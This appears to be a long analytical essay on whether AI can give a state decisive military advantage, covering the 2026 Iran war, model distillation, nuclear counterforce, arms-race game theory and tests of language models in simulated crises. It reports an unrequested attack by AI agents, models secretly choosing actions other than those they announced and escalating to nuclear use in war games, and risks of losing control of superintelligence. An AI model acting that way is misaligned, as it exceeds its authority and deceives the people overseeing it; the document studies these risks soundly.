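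Arquilla concluded in August that strategic air power had failed yet again, even with AI's help. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War at Six Months* (2026), Steven Cook wrote that Trump had expected to win in four to six weeks and had misjudged Iran's willingness to resist. Shipping was less safe than before the war, American partners in the Gulf were exposed to attack, and Iran had more reason than ever to build a nuclear weapon. Cook called this a strategic defeat for Washington unless it could reverse these setbacks.

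Much of this disagreement is about which aims to count. Cooper's aim was to weaken Iran's forces, and the bombing did so. President Trump had larger aims, which included destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities and ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). About a month into the war, American sources told Reuters that a third of the missile and drone arsenal was destroyed and another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried. By Trump's own standard, the war has so far fallen short, and it has added a problem at Hormuz that he has to solve.

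By July, according to reporting that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Maven could identify targets quickly, but Iran had few left that were worth hitting, and it went on fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Hormuz shows why fast, large-scale strikes can fail to bring victory. Iran needs only enough drones, mines and missiles to hit a ship now and then to frighten tanker owners, and so far even rapid bombing has not taken that ability away.

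### How far one war can test the premise

The United States had command of the air, a capable ally, a much poorer opponent and AI that Iran could not match. It killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day, but his son replaced him. Because conditions favoured the United States, its struggle is strong evidence against the idea that AI of the kind available in 2026 turns firepower into political results. O'Connor points out that the United States also had overwhelming superiority and important technical advantages in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Turning such advantages into political results was already difficult, and AI seems to have made it little easier.

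The war is much weaker evidence on other questions. Nobody can rerun it without Maven, so AI's contribution can't be separated from that of the aircraft, bombs and Israeli intelligence. It was also an attempt at coercion, which works only if the other government gives something up. An army that finds and hits tanks quickly may be able to stop an invasion without the invader agreeing to anything, because an invader without tanks cannot take the capital. Fast targeting could therefore help the small democracy hold its border even though it has not helped Washington reopen a strait.

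Amodei could also fairly reply that the war tested better targeting software and not his claim about superhuman strategy. His claim concerns a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, whereas in February the Pentagon had very good mapping software with a language model attached. This reply preserves the premise, but the premise then rests on a forecast and no longer on anything AI has done in a war.

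### How a lead leaks away

Even an advantage that wins battles is of limited use if rivals copy it in a few months. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17 per cent in 2023. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two chat answers they prefer, which is a poor guide to military value. But the figure fits with Anthropic's estimate in May that the American lead was "several months" or more.

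The gap in compute is far wider. It would be about elevenfold if Washington tightened its export controls, according to the estimate Anthropic cited. So China has come close to the American frontier with a fraction of the chips, which it could have done in several ways.

*Distillation* worries Elbaum most. A company sends many questions to a rival's model, the "teacher", and records the answers. It then adjusts the parameters of its own model, the "student", to make it more likely to produce the same answers. The company doesn't have to break into anything, because the teacher's owner sells the answers. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn that too.

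Elbaum gives the example of Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers built in 2023 for about $600. That price is slightly misleading because it covered only the work of training Llama, an existing Meta model, to imitate the answers of an OpenAI model. Alpaca's general knowledge of language came from Llama's original training, whose cost Elbaum puts at $82,000. This imitation method, called distillation, lets a follower skip expensive steps, but the follower still needs a decent model to start with and cannot copy a model that the leader has not let anyone use. Distillation is therefore better for staying a few months behind than for getting ahead.

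Elbaum therefore wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers inside the leading AI companies and, when the officers spot a breakthrough, to arrange a period of exclusive access before the public release. Nobody could distill the model during that period. But the companies fund their research by selling models, so each month of secrecy costs them income, and a military lead that depends on secrecy ends when the sales begin.

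*Open-weight models* spread abilities even more directly, because a follower can use one without learning how it was made. A company can't withdraw a model once it has published it, and any army can retrain the model on its own data and remove its safeguards. China has emphasised open models, so other countries can now get much of what a near-frontier model offers without asking the US or Chinese government.

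*Theft* could close the whole gap at once. Training a frontier model takes months and a vast number of chips, but the result is a set of files that someone can copy. Thieves can also take the methods. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Espionage also helped end the American nuclear monopoly, as the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow.

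*Chip smuggling* narrows the gap in compute, and the American case over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers shows that it can be a large business. But it is slower than theft, because smugglers have to move every chip physically and do it again with each new generation. That may be why the gap in compute has lasted while the gap in models has shrunk.

Compute matters after training as well. If the two countries had equally good models but one had 11 times as many chips of the same quality, that country could run 11 times as many copies at once to plan operations, search for software flaws or do research. Supporters of superiority would do better to rely on this advantage than on the quality of the best American model, because rivals have found model quality much easier to match.

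### Being first or using it widely

Some scholars think that spreading AI through an economy matters more than building the best model. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that the countries that gained the most power from earlier industrial revolutions were often not the ones that pioneered the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States rose further because it spread machine tools and standard parts through its economy and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them. A century later Japan had the advantage in several kinds of electronics, while the United States made wider use of computers.

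Ding's explanation applies to *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which can improve almost every kind of work. They pay off slowly, after many firms have reorganised around them, so a country gains more from skilled people and wide adoption than from an early lead in research. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, puts AI in the same class and notes that electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. It suggests that a few American and Chinese companies are competing for market share, and that people have mistaken this for a contest between nations. It argues that the arms-race metaphor harms every country except the United States and China, because it makes AI policy look like a choice of sides when these countries need to find and reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers.

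Maven's history supports Ding's view more than the racers'. The project began in 2017, but the Pentagon didn't order it made a permanent item in the defence budget until March 2026. In April 2025, according to CSIS, government auditors found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding the wider command network that Maven is meant to serve. Adoption has since sped up considerably, and CSIS infers that Maven's users grew from 20,000 to about 80,000 in roughly a year. But those users still relied on the database that listed a school as a naval facility.

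The Pentagon also found that its lead depended partly on a private company. When it quarrelled with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, it labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required its contractors to remove Claude from their military products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had depended on one AI supplier and could not simply switch to another.

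Ding's argument is weaker when applied to security because his cases unfolded over decades and explain which countries grew rich and powerful in the long run. If AI brings a military crisis in the next three years, a broad base of engineers in 2050 will not help. The argument for being first is strongest if AI progress is about to become very fast.

### Whether research by AI could widen the gap

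The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage". He argued that the importance of a lead depends on how long it is compared with the transition to superintelligence. If the transition takes a week, a project six months ahead will finish before anyone else has started. If it takes twenty years, the same lead could be trivial, because several projects will go through the transition almost together.

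Some evidence now suggests that AI progress is speeding up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, also from November, used OpenAI's published figures on how well its base models predict unseen text. It found that their prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

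Faster AI progress can widen a lead in ability even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind an American one, with progress measured in months at the old pace. If both companies double their pace, the Chinese company still reaches each milestone six months late, but those six months now contain 12 months' worth of progress. If only the American company doubles its pace, it gains 24 months' worth of progress in a year while its rival gains 12, and the gap grows from six months' worth to 18.

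METR's finding makes the idea of a runaway lead much harder to dismiss than it was a year ago, but it doesn't show that one is under way. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with Chinese companies, which can also use AI in their research. The tasks were well specified, unlike most problems in war and strategy. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

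Two features of automated research do favour the leader. If AI supplies most of the researchers, the scarce resource becomes the compute to run them and their experiments, and compute is where the United States is furthest ahead. A company can also use its best model for research without selling access to it, so rivals cannot distill it.

### Decisive advantage and nuclear retaliation

A much better model is several steps away from a decisive strategic advantage. The leader would have to turn its discoveries into weapons, build them in quantity and train forces to use them, all before its rivals caught up, stole the designs or sabotaged the projects. Factories, mines and test ranges speed up more slowly than software does. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei himself lists limits on what intelligence can speed up, including the time experiments take and the constraints that people and laws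 impose. Those who expect a decisive lead reply that AI will learn to run robots and factories as well. It may, but rivals could see the factories being built, which they can't do with a model being trained.

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest obstacle to turning a lead in AI into lasting military power. The leader cannot impose its will on a rival that can still destroy the leader's cities, at least on any matter the rival would risk annihilation for. The war in Iran did not pose this problem because Iran had no nuclear weapons, but China and Russia have them. A lead in AI would be decisive against those two countries only if it could prevent retaliation, by destroying their weapons first, shooting down the missiles that survived, or stopping the order to fire.

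Amodei's suggestion that AI might do this is plausible. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors were already making it easier to destroy nuclear forces, which had long relied on thick concrete and concealment. AI could help by spotting mobile launchers in large numbers of satellite images or detecting traces of submarines in ocean noise.

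But the attacker has to destroy almost every launcher. If a rival has 200 nuclear launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, ten survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 is about 1 in 30,000 (0.95^200). At 99 per cent per launcher, that chance is still only 13 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is just over 80 per cent. Missile defences could intercept some of the missiles fired from surviving launchers, but each one that got through could destroy a city.

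Iran offers a rough comparison. After a month of bombing with the help of Maven, and with control of the air, the United States could confirm that it had destroyed a third of Iran's missile and drone arsenal. That arsenal was far larger than 200 launchers, and not all of it was worth bombing, so a disarming strike would be easier in those respects. But a nuclear power would not allow an attacker a month. The most capable targeting system in the world also wrongly listed the building at Minab as a military site, though it had stood in the same place for years with a football pitch outside. A disarming strike would depend on the same kind of intelligence about weapons that their owners move and hide.

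The calculation changes if the launchers do not fail independently. An attacker that disabled the rival's command system could stop all 200 at once, which makes Amodei's fears about blinded satellites and deceived operators more serious than his fear about submarines. States began preparing for this danger long before AI. Britain always keeps a missile submarine at sea, carrying a handwritten letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. To defeat that arrangement, an attacker would have to find the submarine or deceive its crew, who can go for long periods without sending a message. It would also have to be sure that the whole plan would work, despite being unable to rehearse it against the real opponent. Even if an AI system one day estimated a 99 per cent chance of success, a president would still have to decide whether to trust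 the estimate and whether to accept a 1 per cent chance of losing several cities.

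## How rivals respond to a bid for dominance

The odds of destroying 200 launchers hold only if their owner waits for the attack. A government that saw such an attack becoming possible could build more launchers, hide them better, speed up its own AI programme or strike first. Critics therefore argue that seeking dominance creates the danger it is meant to remove. Supporters answer that rivals are arming anyway and would see restraint as weakness. Political scientists had much the same dispute about the Soviet Union, and Robert Jervis set out the best-known version in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

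### Spirals and deterrence

Jervis contrasted two explanations of how rivals end up at war. In the *spiral model*, both states mainly want to be safe but are caught in a security dilemma, and each takes the other's new weapons as proof of hostility. In the *deterrence model*, one state wants gains and probes for weakness, and each concession persuades it that its next demand will succeed. The usual example of a spiral is the arming and mobilising that led to war in 1914. For failed deterrence it is Munich in 1938, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, six months before he occupied Prague.

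The spiral model and the deterrence model imply opposite policies. According to *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of MIT course notes on Jervis's chapter, war results from a misjudgement in both models. In the spiral model, a government threatens its rival and expects it to behave better, but the rival becomes frightened and behaves worse. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions with the same expectation, but the rival concludes that the government's later warnings are bluffs.

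The small democracy's choice between minefields and long-range drones therefore depends on what its neighbour wants. Minefields are the wiser purchase if the neighbour wants only a quiet border, but if it wants the democracy's main port, going without the drones may invite an attack.

Governments often choose wrongly because they see themselves as peaceful and assume the other side does too, so they read its fear as malice. But some spirals happen without any misunderstanding. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera describes states that knowingly threaten others because they see no other way to protect themselves. Diplomacy can clear up a misunderstanding, but it won't help much when both sides already understand each other.

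### What would show which model fits China

The MIT notes suggest asking whether a rival is an aggressor, whether its claims are legitimate, and what the rival itself believes about both. A state that knows it is taking something it has no right to will see a concession as weakness, but one that sincerely believes it is in the right may not, and threatening that state is more dangerous. Concessions are also riskier when the rival is strong or when they help it enforce its next demand.

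These tests give conflicting results for China. Beijing regards its claim to Taiwan as legitimate, which makes threats more dangerous. But China is also strong, and conceding advanced chips would add to its power, because it could use them to develop its next weapons.

Chinese policy documents can support either model. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan, which included military uses, to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and warned, as a frightened state would, that China faced technological surprise and a growing gap with the leading armed forces. In the same paper, China promised never to seek hegemony but refused to rule out using force over Taiwan.

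Chinese officials' statements in 2026 have been conciliatory. In June, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told reporters that AI should not "slide into an arena of confrontation", as translated in Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). She also pointed to China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). In September she responded to American accusations that Chinese companies had copied US technology. She credited China's progress to self-reliance and openness and called on the two AI powers to cooperate, according to 中华网's *中美都是人工智能大国 应加强合作 共促AI向善发展* (2026). Five days later, her colleague Guo Jiakun replied to American companies that had called Chinese AI a threat, saying that spreading such talk served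 nobody's interests. Both 中华网 and 中国军网, the Chinese military's news site, carried his statement.

Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank but not a government official, took a harder line. At a conference in Malaysia, he accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and said China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). If the Chinese government shares his view, it will respond to an American bid for dominance with a matching effort.

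None of these statements settles the question, because a frightened China and an ambitious one would both talk this way in public. Beijing's actions, including their timing, are better evidence. If the spiral model is right, Chinese programmes should grow after American moves and slow when Washington holds back. If the deterrence model is right, they should grow whatever Washington does, and Beijing should press harder when it sees weakness.

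China's state investment in chips does not clearly show how it responds to American policy. Anthropic argues that Beijing would race anyway, citing as partial evidence chip programmes that began before the American export controls. The first national fund, of about 139 billion yuan, dates from 2014, and the controls date from October 2022. The largest round, 344 billion yuan, came in May 2024, after the controls. But each round had been larger than the one before, so the controls may have added little. Beijing's response to American restraint would be more useful evidence, but Washington has not tried restraint.

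Weapons are another clue, though an ambiguous one. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile grew from just over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Fear of a disarming strike could explain that growth, but so could a desire to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Historians could use minutes of private meetings to distinguish between these motives, but they usually don't get access to those records until decades later.

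Both models probably fit, but on different issues. China wants a gain at Taiwan's expense, so weakness there could invite an attack. It also wants its government and nuclear deterrent to survive, and it fears American strength that could threaten them. Sea mines and anti-ship missiles around Taiwan would make an invasion harder without threatening Beijing, but an American lead in AI large enough to disarm China would threaten the government and deterrent it most wants to protect.

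### A race as a two-player game

How a rival responds also depends on what it thinks winning is worth. In a simple game that makes this precise, two states each choose whether to race for powerful military AI or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one state's payoffs, and its rival's are the same.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
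| State races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must be more than two-thirds. At 70 per cent, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, but at 60 per cent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6.

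Neither state wants to race if the other won't. But if each thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold back, both will race, and each will get a payoff of 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. It is close to the spiral model, since fear alone causes the race.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. This is greater than 4*p*, the value of restraint, for every possible value of *p*. The game is now a *prisoner's dilemma*. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, so trust no longer helps.

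Everything else in the game stayed the same, so the change comes entirely from what winning alone is worth:

| Value of racing alone | Holding back pays if the rival's chance of doing so is above |
|---|---|
| −4 | 20% |
| 0 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 3.5 | 80% |
| 4 or more | never |

People who disagree about racing mostly disagree about this number. Suppose that winning is worth 5 if the winner keeps control of its AI and −5 if it doesn't. With no risk of losing control, racing alone is worth 5. With a 20 per cent risk it is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5, which is 3. The case for racing regardless of the rival fails once the risk passes 10 per cent. If disaster counts as −45 instead, it fails at 2 per cent. (This leaves the other payoffs alone, although a race that both states enter would carry the same risk.)

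Beliefs about the other side matter as much as the real payoffs. Washington might privately value winning alone at 3, while Beijing believes that Washington values it at 5. Beijing would then expect the United States to race whatever China did, and would race too. Public language can therefore affect whether Beijing races. An order headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" and an essay hoping for an "eternal 1991" both suggest that Americans value winning very highly.

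### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, used this reasoning to argue against people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They asked what follows from two of their opponents' assumptions: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They did not try to show that superintelligence is near or that anyone will lose control of it.

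If both hold, a rival will see an American project as a threat to its existence and have reason to stop it before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman think the rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, and gamble that the war would stay limited. They cite a war game about AI races in which states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Joining the leading coalition would then also put the small democracy at risk, because a data centre on its territory would be a target.

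Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without serious risk of such a war, and they find a problem with each. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide the project, but a rival can see the construction and the electricity use. If China can steal the secret research, it keeps pace, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Finally, China might not attack because it expects to win, but that would mean the race is close and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

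If the same assumptions hold, people are more likely to lose control of a superintelligence. It would be decisive only if its abilities grew very fast, since otherwise rivals would catch up. But very fast growth leaves less time to develop methods of control, and a race tempts both sides to move researchers from safety to performance. A system strong enough to defeat any army would also do the most harm if people lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman name a third danger, that the people who control such a system could overpower their own country's democracy.

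They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state's payoff is 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it defects alone, 1 if both defect and 0 if it cooperates alone. A state therefore does better on average by cooperating whenever the chance that the other will cooperate is above one-ninth (10*p* > 2*p* + 1 − *p*). This is why they think inspection of an agreement need not be perfect. But that threshold depends entirely on the payoffs they chose, and a government that expected to control what it built would choose different ones.

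In one of their own examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would go ahead unless something, such as an agreement it could verify, cut the risk from China below 10 per cent.

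The argument is strong against Aschenbrenner, who holds both assumptions. It is much weaker against someone who wants better drones or faster targeting, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing for superintelligence. The argument also describes what rational governments would do if they all believed superintelligence would be decisive. A government that doubts this has little reason to bomb a data centre, and one that fears American retaliation may not dare to. Doubt and fear of retaliation are therefore both ways out of the trap, even if the race isn't close.

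### Tegmark's suicide race

In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), Max Tegmark objects that the entente strategy would set off a *suicide race*, in which both sides lose if either finishes, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. The race would be to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. Tegmark thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He also thinks that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

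Tegmark argues that most alignment work trains models not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to want harmful things. He compares the current approach to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also notes that before approving a nuclear reactor, regulators want the chance of a meltdown to be below one in a million per year, and nobody can offer a comparable figure for AGI. He would let countries press ahead with "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific tasks, but keep AGI off the market until its makers can show that it is safe.

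Tegmark's argument goes further than Katzke and Futerman's. They describe a trust dilemma, in which a state should race if its rival does. In the pure suicide race Tegmark describes, a state gains nothing by joining, because its own victory would be as fatal to it as its rival's. Supporters of racing often ask what would stop China if America stopped. Tegmark answers that China has the same selfish reason to stop, provided it also sees the danger.

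The disagreement therefore depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that this could happen but expect to avoid it. Evidence since 2024 partly supports both sides. The unrequested attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 was a small-scale example of the kind of failure Tegmark feared. But companies have built far more capable models than existed when he wrote, and people still control them. Neither fact is strong evidence about whether people could control a system more capable than its makers.

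A second disagreement is about which catastrophe is worse or more likely. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a permanent worldwide dictatorship may accept a considerable risk of losing control of AI to prevent it. Tegmark replies that building something nobody can control still wouldn't be sensible.

### Whether a lead buys time for caution

Supporters of the entente strategy have a serious answer to both arguments in Amodei's idea that a careful developer could use a long lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner likewise wrote that a comfortable margin would give the United States extra months for safety at the most dangerous stage.

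Suppose the necessary safety work takes nine months. A developer with a 12-month lead can do all of it and still finish three months ahead of its rival. With a three-month lead, it has to either skip most of the work or let the rival overtake it. If the rival is more careless, everyone is safer when the leader stays ahead.

Game theory gives this some support. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that could finish sooner by skimping on safety. The danger was greater when winning depended more on recklessness than on skill, and a leader far ahead on skill has less need to be reckless. But more hostility between the teams also raised the danger. A bid for dominance might therefore lengthen the lead but also make the rival more desperate.

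Katzke and Futerman reject the idea of a safety margin because they think a rival that was clearly losing would attack. As with the trap itself, this prediction holds only if the rival is convinced that losing would be fatal and believes an attack would work. A more practical problem is that the American lead may be only several months, and nobody knows how long the safety work would take.

The leader must also be willing to slow down. Leavy objects to Amodei's plan because any slowdown by the leader helps the country behind. A worried president would find this objection more convincing as the race neared its end. The argument for a safety margin holds only for a government that sets the conditions for slowing down in advance and keeps to them.

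### AI models in simulated crises

Researchers can't start real crises to study how fear and bluff work, so some have had AI models play governments in simulated ones. The results also matter because military officers already use models such as Claude in planning.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that made the subject well known. In each game, one model played all eight imaginary nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The games lasted 14 simulated days, and another model described the consequences each day. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with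 neither.

All five models sometimes escalated, suddenly and without a clear pattern. They tended to start arms races but rarely launched nuclear attacks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions outnumbered escalation and that violent actions were outliers. The models are now very old, so the experiment is mainly useful as a starting point.

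Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a harder game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

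| Model | Threatened or signalled nuclear use | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These are shares of the games each model played. GPT-5.2 has the highest share in the last column, but both of its all-out wars came from the accident rule. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding something, even when losing badly.

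Both of Jervis's models appeared in the same tournament. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time and more often escalated, as in a spiral. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents learned to exploit its consistent restraint. It lost every such game against the other two AI models despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. Restraint was safe when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, in a game that ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling.

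GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. It won 75 per cent of the timed games. This is directly relevant to a race for superintelligence, in which the state that was behind would know it had limited time to act. But the games with time limits also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

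Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, stripped the problem down almost to the two-player game. In each round, two models chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Attacking alone ranked highest, then mutual restraint, then mutual attack, with being attacked while doing nothing last. That is the same order as in the version of the race game where winning alone is worth 5. He ran each version 80 times across four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

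| Version | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players told there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

If the game had only one round, a player would always gain by attacking. With more rounds to come, a player can gain by keeping the peace, and about a third of the basic games stayed peaceful throughout. Nonbinding messages reduced the number of wars. Knowing which round is last removes the incentive to keep the peace. Nobody has anything to lose by attacking in that round, so each side is tempted to attack in the round before, and so on back to the start. A decisive lead in AI would be something like a known last round, because a state that expects to lose all power to respond has little future to protect.

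The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much more caution about nuclear weapons. It put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers choosing to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. The share choosing nuclear use was below 2 per cent for every model and zero for Claude.

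The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. Models advising North Korea chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent when they advised the United States in the same situations. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But advice that can change from a nuclear threat to talks without any new facts is a poor basis for choosing either.

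Instructions and settings also strongly affect how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its answers less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict off-the-shelf models in national security are premature. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model, and an officer who wanted bolder advice could presumably raise the score just as easily.

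### What such games can show about governments

The rates of nuclear use in these games are not forecasts. Governments have gone through many crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, but at least one side used them in 95 per cent of the games in Payne's tournament. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or that the human record is short and lucky. The rules probably also matter, because his games had to produce a winner and some scenarios included a warning to a leader that the opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues used different questions and found almost no nuclear use.

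Few of these studies compare the models with people. One that does, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), gave six models the same exercises as university students, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Both groups chose harsher actions as the exercise went on, but the models explained theirs mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. These results may not hold for presidents or in a longer crisis, but they suggest that models' choices can move further from people's as events unfold, which is when a government would most need their advice.

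Comparisons within one game are more useful than the overall rates. When Chupilkin let the players send messages and changed nothing else, there were fewer wars, so the messages probably caused the drop for those models. He warns against assuming that messages would have the same effect on Washington and Beijing. The models were also trained on a great deal of strategic theory. If a model behaves as Jervis predicted, it may be repeating what Jervis and similar theorists wrote, so its behavior is weak independent evidence that he was right.

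The games are better evidence about the advice a government might get from its own AI. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons every time it faced a deadline, but a ministry that tested it only in calm, open-ended exercises could have judged it almost too peaceful to be useful.

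## What the pursuit of dominance does to freedom at home

The case for dominance assumes that a free society can hold overwhelming power with restraint and stay free. In January 1941, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell gave reasons to doubt this in *The Garrison State*.

Lasswell argued that once aircraft could destroy cities, civilians were in as much danger as soldiers, so governments had a reason to organise the whole of society for war. He expected power to pass from businessmen, whose skill is bargaining, to soldiers, whom he called specialists on violence. To run a modern country, soldiers would have to learn management and propaganda as well as fighting. They would make everyone work and replace elections with plebiscites, while still talking about democracy. Lasswell presented this as a danger to prepare for and did not claim it was inevitable.

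The United States stayed ready for war for more than forty years during the Cold War without the military taking power. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg gave much of the credit to Americans' distrust of their own government. President Truman asked for universal military training, but Congress never put it into effect. President Eisenhower held down military spending partly because he feared what higher taxes and tighter controls would do to the country. The government bought most of its weapons from private companies instead of making them in its own arsenals, and it ended the draft in 1973. Friedberg argued that these limits helped the United States win, because the Soviet Union had nothing like them and exhausted its economy.

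His reply is more convincing about who governed than about civil liberties. During the same decades the FBI secretly harassed Martin Luther King and other activists, and the National Security Agency and its predecessors collected copies of Americans' international telegrams. The public learned the extent of this only when a Senate committee investigated in 1975. Still, the Senate was free to investigate, and Congress put new legal limits on surveillance in 1978.

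### Power that needs fewer people

The brakes Friedberg described worked because the government needed things from many people, including taxes, recruits and the cooperation of business. AI weakens some of these brakes. Private investors pay for most frontier models, so Congress has less spending to refuse. Drone swarms don't require draftees, whose parents might complain to their representatives. The government still needs the AI companies, but there are only a few of them.

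Governments have also needed people to carry out their orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Secret policing needs even more willing people. In 1989 East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informers. At that ratio the United States would need 1.9 million full-time staff. Software that transcribes calls and sorts messages could replace most of them, including any who might have leaked files.

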